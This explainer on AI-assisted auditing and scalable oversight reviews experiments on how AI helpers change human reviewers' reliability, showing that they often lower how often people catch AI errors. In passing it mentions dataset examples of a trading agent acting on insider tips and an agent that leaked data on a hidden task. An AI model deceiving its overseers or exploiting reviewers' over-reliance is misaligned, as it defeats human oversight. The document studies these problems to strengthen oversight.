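# Can AI help human auditors check other AI systems, and does that make human oversight more reliable?

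## What it means for AI to help a human auditor

In AI-assisted auditing, a person uses one AI system to help check the work of another. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. Some researchers, including Bridgers, Jain and colleagues in *Human-AI Complementarity*, also call the field "amplified oversight". The AI's help can expose faults that the person would have missed, but it can also lead the person to approve faulty work.

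Suppose an AI coding agent has rewritten the login system of a web service. The change is 1,400 lines across thirty files, and an engineer has to approve it before it goes live. A second AI has reviewed the change and written a one-paragraph summary and a list of six suspected faults, with the worst first. The engineer can check those six and approve, or read all thirty files. The engineer is the auditor, the coding agent is the audited system, and the AI that wrote the list is the assistant. Uplift is the change in the auditor's reliability from having the assistant, and it can be negative.

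The AI company Anthropic released a tool of this kind in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes how several AI agents search a proposed change for bugs in parallel, filter out false alarms, rank the remaining bugs by severity and post an overview with notes on particular lines. A person still decides whether to approve the change. In one case, the tool marked a routine-looking one-line change as critical because it would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. Anthropic also reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but it measures how often engineers agree with a tool that is meant to support their own judgement. It also leaves out every bug that both the tool and the engineer missed.

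The assistant may be the audited system itself, run a second time with different instructions. It may also be a related model, such as an older one from the same developer, or an unrelated model from another company. The choice matters because a model that overlooked a fault while writing code may well overlook it again while reviewing that code, and a copy of the audited system may hide whatever the original is hiding. Using another company's model helps less than one might hope. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with a Claude model and a Gemini model on safety-relevant tasks, and found that the two models shared more mistakes with each other than either shared with the people.

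### Where people serve as the check

During training, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer uses these judgements to adjust the model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Before release, auditors probe the finished model for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Once it is in use, automated filters flag suspicious actions for people to review. In *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that a person will eventually need to confirm any consequential step that follows from such a filter. When something has gone wrong, investigators read the logs to work out what the system did.

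Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for such oversight and describes it as perhaps the last safeguard against the risks of AI. The paper notes that proposals for human oversight usually don't specify what it should involve.

Shi and colleagues point out that training builds a rater's errors into the system. A rater who prefers a bad answer therefore teaches the model to give more answers like it, whereas an engineer who approves a bad change lets one fault through.

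### Why people fall short alone

The most obvious difficulty is length. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of file order in code review, estimates that each additional file in a change cuts the odds that a given file gets a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would reduce those odds to roughly 40% of their original level. Files near the top of the list drew more comments, yet they also held a disproportionate share of the bugs that reviewers missed.

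Human auditors may also lack the expertise to judge what they are checking. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, listed outcomes that an unaided person can hardly evaluate, such as machine code, a folded protein, the internal activations of a neural network, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear late. Professional programmers can have the same problem, since auditors of automated AI research may often be reviewing code they do not know, as UK AISI notes. On some tasks even experts with plenty of time judge badly, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) counts many AI safety research tasks among them.

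Auditors are also usually short of time. Anthropic says that code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, and that reviewers were skimming many changes that needed a close read.

A subtler problem is that faults may be rare, which makes it hard for an auditor to stay attentive. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell by half. Comments per review dropped from 1.01 in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

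Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That inference is weaker than it looks, because they had no measure of the code's quality and the agents received updates during those months. If the code improved, reviewers had less to comment on, so fewer comments could reflect sound judgement as easily as fatigue.

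### Direct help and subtle help

An AI assistant can help an auditor directly by finding a fault, fetching a source, or running a test and reporting the result. Direct help gives the auditor something to verify. An assistant can also help subtly, by choosing what the auditor looks at, in what order, and how it is described. Subtle help is much harder to check because it can be given without making any claim.

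One experiment shows how much the value of direct help can vary. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in twelve small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers were doing an auditor's task, although the programs were not an AI's work. They reviewed one program alone, another starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that named every planted fault, which the researchers passed off as the AI's own. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults both when working alone and when starting from the GPT-4 review. With the complete list, they usually reported all of them.

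The GPT-4 reviews already identified 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. These developers tended to stay with the code the AI had flagged, and across all their reviews they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. One serious fault that GPT-4 missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. The AI's review did not save time either, because people had to read and check it.

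GPT-4 is a weak reviewer by today's standards, and a current model would come closer to the complete list. But developers found roughly what was on whichever list they were given, and that worrying result does not depend on GPT-4. Tufano and colleagues recommend using the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code-reviewing agents, still cites the experiment as a caution against over-trust.

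Direct help may also leave people worse off than no help. In tests by Shi and colleagues, raters with AI assistance recognised fewer of the AI agents' unsafe plans than unassisted raters did, but more of the safe ones. The comparison does not establish that assistance caused the difference, but over-reliance would be expected to produce this pattern. Over-reliance means following the assistant into an error that the person would have avoided alone.

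The evidence on subtle help is mostly about the order in which reviewers see files. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which reviewers saw the same code change with its files in one of two orders. 34 participants found a particular defect when the file containing it came first, compared with 18 when it came last. An assistant could therefore help by putting the riskiest files first. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes an earlier trial with 29 expert reviewers in which deliberate reordering led to 23% more comments and somewhat better identification of the files that most needed attention. But if the assistant ranks the files badly, the dangerous one may come last, and the reviewer may have no reason to suspect it.

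Highlighting carries a similar risk. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) presents Spotlight, a tool that highlights regions of files in an AI-written code change based on the concerns that human reviewers act on. This should help reviewers find familiar kinds of faults sooner, but the tool would presumably not highlight the kinds they habitually ignore.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 278 people read Amazon's AI summaries and ordinary customer reviews of products. Whichever source people saw first anchored their opinion, and only customer reviews could shift it afterwards. Participants often underestimated how much the AI summaries had swayed them. An auditor with a professional duty may read more critically than a shopper, but the engineer with the thirty files would probably still read the summary first. Phrasing also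 matters. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) cites research in which people often took optional-sounding suggestions better than directive ones. An auditor might therefore dismiss a correct objection because it is phrased as an order.

### Where the idea came from

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper's example was a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its training would reward whatever a user would be happy with after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the developer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal may learn to hide the mess under the rug. The remedies the paper discussed were mostly ways to make better use of limited human attention.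 In one, the robot receives the careful evaluation only occasionally and learns which of the quicker signals predict it. This applies a person's judgement to more cases but doesn't improve that judgement.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, considered the harder case, in which the person looks carefully and still misses the flaw. They imagined a system that learns both to answer questions and to point out flaws in answers. In notation adapted from theirs, let *q* be a question, *x* the AI's answer, and *H*(*q*, *x*) the human's verdict, with 1 for "accept". An AI trained on this verdict alone needs only an *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, and an answer with a well-hidden flaw can meet that condition. If an assistant can raise any objection *y* before the human decides, the AI needs an *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*, so one good objection is enough for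 the human to reject a bad answer.

Objections can be wrong too. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI recommends a holiday in Bali, another objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Because each reply can be challenged in turn, they proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The proposal depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as a question for experiment.

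Later in 2018 Leike and colleagues built the assistant into a training scheme called recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent A₁ using only their own feedback. A₁ then helps them evaluate a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. To train an AI that writes novels, for instance, the user would have assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, so each assistant's job is simpler than that of the agent it helps evaluate. Leike and colleagues thought some of these agents might be copies of one model.

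They acknowledged that if the user forgets to have some aspect of the work assessed, the next agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They also acknowledged that the person's share of the evaluation shrinks at every step. They left open whether errors accumulate. If A₁ misleads the auditor, the auditor will train a worse A₂, which then assists in the next round.

### The question as researchers put it now

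UK AISI has turned these ideas into questions that researchers can test. It says its Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project, and in some cases more. Its agenda describes a set-up in which the model in training knows more about the task than its human raters and any AI helpers they have. UK AISI also assumes that the outputs have a true quality that somebody could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it immediately. Without that assumption, there would be no way to tell a helpful assistant from a merely persuasive one.

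For auditing in particular, UK AISI asks for trials with human participants on the "uplift (and risks)" of giving auditors specialised AI tools. It suggests realistic settings, such as finding real vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code, and asks for ways to keep auditors alert when almost everything they see is harmless. It also asks how people's use of AI helpers compares with the best possible use, and whether they tend to ignore the helpers or follow them uncritically.

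Several of the institute's researchers make the broader case for this work in *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues). People are handing consequential tasks to AI agents that solve expert-level problems but fail in unintuitive ways. These agents are not subject to the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to other people. Keeping them in line depends on human judgement at every stage, from curating training data to overseeing the finished system, yet researchers have hardly studied how people make these judgements. Voudouris and colleagues see the central task as amplifying human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more behaviour to monitor and move beyond what people can assess unaided.

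Developers increasingly let AI models do the rating, which makes the role of human judgement less direct. People still write the principles those models apply and decide whether the results are acceptable.

Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, their values differ and are contested, they can attend to only a limited amount of work, they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot reliably verify anything outside their expertise. A fault-finding assistant most directly addresses the limits on attention and expertise. It can do much less about contested values, because people disagree over what counts as a fault. It could reduce bias or add to it, since an assistant that chooses what the auditor reads first can introduce new bias.

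## How to measure whether help makes an auditor more reliable

To measure whether an assistant makes auditors more reliable, experimenters can choose items whose correct answers they know, then have some auditors judge them alone and others judge them with the assistant. They need to compare the two groups' accuracy separately on the items the assistant gets right and the items it gets wrong. Average accuracy across all items can rise just because auditors copy an assistant that is usually right, even though an auditor who always copies it never catches its mistakes.

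### Splitting the average

Shi and colleagues provide the definitions. Let *A* be 1 when the AI's own verdict on an item is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let *H* be the same for the human. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which only the human is right. The risk, *R*, is the share on which only the AI is right:

Ω = Pr(*H* = 1, *A* = 0)

*R* = Pr(*H* = 0, *A* = 1)

The names come from routing, which means choosing for each item whether to use the human's verdict or the AI's. If a system uses the AI's verdict by default, switching to the human's fixes an error when the item is in Ω and creates one when it is in *R*.

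A perfect router would pick a right verdict whenever either judge had one. It would succeed on every item the AI gets right, plus those that only the human gets right, so its accuracy would be Pr(*A* = 1) + Ω. This equals Pr(*H* = 1) + *R*, the human's accuracy plus the share of items that only the AI gets right. The router therefore beats the AI by Ω and the human by *R*, and its gain over the better of the two is min(Ω, *R*). If either quantity is zero, one judge is right whenever the other is, and combining them gains nothing over using the better judge alone.

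Two further quantities describe the human's performance on each side of the split. The correction rate, *q*₀ = Pr(*H* = 1 | *A* = 0), is the share of the AI's errors on which the human verdict is right. Its counterpart, *q*₁ = Pr(*H* = 1 | *A* = 1), is the human's accuracy where the AI is right. Overall human accuracy is a weighted sum of them:

Pr(*H* = 1) = *q*₁ · Pr(*A* = 1) + *q*₀ · Pr(*A* = 0)

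If the AI is right on 95% of items, the correction rate has a weight of only 0.05 in average accuracy. The correction rate could drop from 40% to 20% and lower average accuracy by only one point, and a rise of about one point in *q*₁ would cancel even that. So the better the AI becomes, the less we can learn from average accuracy about whether anyone would notice its errors.

Average accuracy is the right measure if the auditor's verdict is final and all errors are equally serious. But people usually keep a human in the process as a check on the AI, and *q*₀ is the measure to use for that purpose.

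### What help did to 416 raters

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Participants judged, for instance, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a claim about a culture was true. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human verdict.

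One group of raters worked alone. A second group saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled these answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply picking its top answer. For a third group, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then either broke the unresolved parts down further or assembled a final answer for the rater to review.

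Human accuracy changed little with help, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and to 64.5% with subtasks. But the correction rate fell sharply with both methods. It fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, measured against Sonnet's errors, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks, measured against Gemini's.

The first of these results is easy to check by hand. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, or 653 in every thousand. Raters working alone were right on about 76.3% of those 653 (*q*₁) and 36.7% of the 347 that Sonnet got wrong (*q*₀). That gives 498 and 127 correct verdicts, or 62.5% in total. With candidate answers, *q*₁ rose to 83.6% and *q*₀ fell to 20.6%, giving 546 and 71, or 61.7% in total. Overall accuracy fell by less than a point because the raters gained 48 correct verdicts where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, which was 44% of their useful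 corrections.

| | Alone, against Sonnet | With candidate answers | Alone, against Gemini | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| *q*₁, accuracy where the AI is right | 76.3% | 83.6% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| *q*₀, correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity Ω | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Accuracy of a perfect router | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

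The subtask result is the more worrying of the two. Accuracy rose by two points, but the best performance that any combination of human and AI could achieve fell by five points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have adopted the method.

Real routers fell far short of that ceiling. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. A router has to guess which items belong to Ω, and the confidence scores predicted this poorly.

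One item shows how help and routing interact. A trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager in a report that it had received the tips and considered them. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggested answers included both "yes, deceptive" and "no", each with a reason. All three assisted raters chose "yes", though with less confidence than the unaided raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to pass the item to a human, but this would have led to the correct answer only if that human had not seen Sonnet's suggestions.

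Offering alternatives generally did not help much. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% of the time on a dataset about which of two replies a user would prefer. Subtasks often left the person little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

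Some losses had causes other than copying. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was right, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three started from a different pre-filled fact and ended with a different wrong director.

### How far to trust the result

The raters were crowd workers, and Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies, without records showing random assignment. The results may therefore differ between conditions because different people took part in each. For the household-robot dataset, only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements. Still, a difference in ability between groups should move *q*₁ and *q*₀ in the same direction. Under both kinds of help, *q*₁ rose and *q*₀ fell, as one would expect if the assistant pulled people towards its own answers.

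The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because only Sonnet supplied candidate answers and only Gemini supplied subtasks. The raters did not always see the verdict that the researchers used for scoring. On two of the datasets, the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants could not. This probably explains part of why accuracy fell by 26 points with candidate answers on the factual search questions. On a small dataset about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

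The researchers also chose datasets on which models still made many mistakes, and both models are weaker than today's best. In ordinary use, an auditor would see far fewer AI errors, so the effect on average accuracy would be even harder to detect.

Mistakes in the ground truth can also look like over-reliance on the AI. On one agent transcript, assisted raters seemed to have accepted a false accusation from the AI. When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had leaked data. The ground-truth label apparently recorded whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded.

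Shi and colleagues describe two errors of their own that nearly spoiled the comparison. Some older judgements had no label for the type of help, so the software counted them as unaided. On the factual search questions, this gave the unaided group 7.26 answers per item, against about 3.15 for the assisted groups. Majority votes are more accurate when more raters take part. If each rater is independently right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority vote of three raters is right 64.8% of the time and that of seven is right 71.0% of the time. The extra votes made the unaided raters look better than they were and reversed the apparent effect of help.

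The other error had the opposite effect and accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on the cultural dataset. The questions required four true-or-false judgements, and the software accepted them in only one format. It silently dropped 25.8% of the unaided answers but only 0.08% of those given with subtasks, because the assisted interface forced people to use the right format. A more tolerant parser recovered 1,376 ratings. Other labs could easily make either error, and readers couldn't detect it from a published average.

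### Whether other experiments agree

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a milder result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on items where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which seems too strong because people did no worse on the model's errors than they had done alone. The results do show that most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions. The comparison covered only 122 items, so it could have missed a moderate fall in how often people corrected the model's errors.

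A much larger body of data does show a fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, some by dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists. Its estimates imply that AI advice raised human accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, advice raised accuracy by roughly three points on average.

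Berger and colleagues propose an alternative to AI advice in which a human and an AI judge each case independently, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree. This was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points when the datasets were pooled. Yet on the cases the AI got wrong, it was about 17 points less accurate than a single unaided person. The procedure therefore improves overall accuracy but is a worse safeguard against the AI's errors than one person working alone.

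These comparisons show that help changed the group's answers, but not which people changed their minds. To find that out, an experimenter can record each person's judgement before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. If a person starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping their answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. If they start out wrong and the advice is right, changing their answer is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance, also called under-reliance.

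Under-reliance can be the larger problem. In the data of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people answering questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of the chances to correct a wrong answer (under-reliance) and gave up only 1.7% of their right answers (over-reliance). But when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%, so even a low overall rate of over-reliance can hide a much higher rate in some cases.

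An experiment that records auditors' own judgements before showing them the assistant's findings may underestimate how much they over-rely on the assistant in normal use. People who have just committed to an answer may defend it, whereas auditors at work often see the assistant's findings before forming a view.

### Three baselines

Researchers can claim that AI help makes an auditor more reliable only if the assisted auditor outperforms the human alone, the AI alone, and an auditor who always follows the assistant's recommendations. The human alone is the easiest to beat, and for years it was often the only comparison researchers made.

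Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, showed how much the choice of baseline matters. They combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and measured effects as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, human–AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone.

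Human-AI combinations did beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the stronger of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. If so, this is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks that people do badly.

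The pattern also holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find 420 newer papers and combine their results. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by an effect size of 0.53, but did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the human or AI was better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so for most of this literature nobody can tell whether the human added anything. The 0.53 estimate may also be too high, since smaller experiments tended to report larger effects.

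Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. In those conditions, human–AI teams tended to perform better relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, particularly when the AI also explained itself. The comparison is across studies, so other differences between them could be responsible. Experiments without feedback may also be more realistic for auditing, because an engineer who approves a change with a hidden fault may not hear about it for months.

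Testing the AI alone also requires more than one measure, because two agents can make the same number of mistakes but differ in how easily a reviewer can find them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI agents that audit clinical records and pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the whole system to reach 76% reliability, a human had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.

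Deferring to the assistant is the same as using the AI alone when the assistant displays the verdict that the AI would give by itself. They differ when the assistant has fewer tools than the benchmarked AI, as in Shi and colleagues' factual tasks, or when it displays several answers. The deference baseline is useful because an auditor can score well just by deferring. An auditor who copied Sonnet's benchmarked verdict on every item would have scored 65.3%, higher than the raters in any of the three conditions, with a correction rate of zero. Agreement with the AI is no better as a measure of skill. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can score well with an accurate system by complying with everything it suggests.

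Another useful comparison is partial deference, in which an auditor copies the AI's verdict on a random share *s* of the items and judges the rest alone. The correction rate then falls to (1 − *s*)*q*₀, while *q*₁ rises to *q*₁ + *s*(1 − *q*₁). With candidate answers, the correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which corresponds to copying about 44% of items. Random copying at that rate would have given an accuracy of nearly 64%, but the real raters managed 61.7% with the same correction rate. The subtask raters' correction rate also fell, but their accuracy was 64.5%, against about 63% for the equivalent random copying. Most of their two-point gain therefore came from something other than indiscriminate copying. The comparison is rough because the assistants did not always display the verdicts used for scoring.

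Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that people trusted the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. An experiment can detect that kind of improvement only if it reports accuracy separately for cases where the AI's verdict was right and cases where it was wrong. Separate figures matter even more when an organisation runs several checks in sequence and relies on the human to catch what the AI reviewers missed.

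### Missed faults and false alarms

Even the correction rate counts every error equally. Suppose two auditors each review 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs. One catches 90 of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 30 sound ones. The other catches 70 and wrongly flags 10. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second misses three times as many faulty outputs.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell faulty from sound outputs from the willingness to flag them. If *h* is the share of faults an auditor catches, *f* the share of sound outputs the auditor wrongly flags, and *Z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

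sensitivity: *d*′ = *Z*(*h*) − *Z*(*f*)

threshold: *c* = −½[*Z*(*h*) + *Z*(*f*)]

Both auditors have a sensitivity of about 1.8. Their thresholds are about −0.38 and +0.38, so the second requires much more evidence before flagging anything.

An assistant can move this threshold without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) randomly assigned 290 people to versions of a word puzzle where they decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy was about the same with and without AI help. But people who received the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, and adding an explanation lowered their threshold further. People who used AI tools to explore the evidence but got no recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone. People who knew more about the task were better at telling sets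 with the theme from sets without it, but their knowledge did not reduce the shift in threshold.

In an audit, the direction of such a shift can matter more than its size. Shi and colleagues' raters rejected 89.7% of unsafe plans without assistance, but only 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Assisted raters also accepted more of the safe plans, so the drop looks like a shift towards approval. That direction matters because a robot that carries out a dangerous task can do far more harm than one that refuses a safe task.

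## Giving the auditor evidence, a verdict or part of the task

An assistant that checks a factual claim can show the auditor its search results, quotations from them, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence in that verdict. Later items in this list reflect more of the assistant's own judgment. An assistant can also do most of a task and hand the auditor only the parts it found difficult.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared several displays using GPT-3.5. They split 80 people into groups of 16, gave each group a different display, and asked them to judge claims that crowd workers had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those given ten Wikipedia passages and 74% for those given an AI explanation that included a verdict. People took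 about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages, so on average the explanation looked like the better tool.

It looked much worse on the claims where the AI's verdict was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
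| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. A reader can catch that without knowing anything about Hughes. Current models presumably contradict themselves less often, so an auditor who sees only an explanation has fewer clues that it is wrong.

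When the AI was wrong, adding the passages to its explanation did little to improve people's accuracy. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but they were still right only 43% of the time. People who saw the passages alone were right 54% of the time, though with 16 people per group, the difference could be chance.

### Sending the doubtful items to people

Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger experiment on the same kind of task. They used the AI's confidence to decide which items people should judge, then tested what to show people on those items.

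The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

The AI rater is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human-written fact-checks. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and picks out the most relevant quotations. It then explains whether the quotations support each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is. Software rejects any run with a quotation that does not appear word for word in the search results.

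The model repeats this process 50 times per sentence, and about 33 runs pass the software's checks. The AI's rating is the most common verdict among those runs, and its confidence is the share of them with that verdict. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence is 0.61.

The system accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. Whether such a rule helps depends on a simple product:

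gain over the AI alone = (share of items sent to people) × (human accuracy on those items − AI accuracy on those items)

The rule sent 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, to people. Human majorities were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so using the human answers raised accuracy on the full set by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. On the full set, human majorities were right 80.6% of the time, or 84.7% according to an appendix to the paper. Both figures are below the AI's. People who are less accurate than the AI overall can therefore improve the result if they are more accurate on the items they receive.

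Bridgers and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 1,918 sentences on which they report the result, which tends to inflate the result. A range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain probably doesn't depend on that particular threshold.

### What to show on the doubtful items

The researchers then divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people and gave each group a different display. One group had no assistance, although its members could search the web themselves. Another saw the assistant's search results, and a third saw those results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

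On the 280 doubtful sentences, unassisted individuals were right 67.3% of the time. Search results with quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other display produced a clear improvement. The evidence for that gain is only moderately strong (*p* = 0.023) because the study compared nine displays against one baseline, and the quotations did not clearly beat most of the other displays.

The evidence is stronger on why the fuller displays failed. On sentences the AI judged correctly, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies they were right on about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. The help and the harm nearly cancelled out, as they did for the raters with candidate answers in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

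People who saw only search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right, reaching 79.3%, but lost nothing when it was wrong, scoring 64.0%. This was the only display that helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong.

One likely reason is that a wrong verdict can rest on sound evidence. The assistant may find the right web page and quote the right passage, then misread it. An auditor who sees only the quotation can read it correctly, without having to notice and overrule the misreading in the assistant's verdict. Bridgers and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, so, as they point out, some of the "wrong" cases probably contained good evidence. Quotations were also the only part of the display that software had checked against a source.

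Selecting the passages also seems to have mattered. People who saw the search results without the selected quotations did no better than people working alone, and they spent longer on each sentence than any other group. The researchers suggest that these raters may have ignored the results, but the extra time makes it more likely that they read a lot of text without finding the useful part.

Showing the AI's confidence did not protect people from its mistakes either. The AI was unsure about all 280 sentences, so the display would have labelled its confidence as low. People who saw the verdict with this label still did worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but that drop could have been chance.

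People over-relied on the fact-check even though the interface warned them in several places that it could mislead them. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who scored at least 80%. The bonus raised unassisted accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so people evidently tried harder, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

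### What practice changed

Bridgers and colleagues ran the best display again with 264 people and took majority votes to see how much evidence-assisted people could add to the whole system. The majorities were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, two points above the 89.3% from routing those sentences to unassisted people. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the researchers had readmitted people from earlier rounds to collect enough votes.

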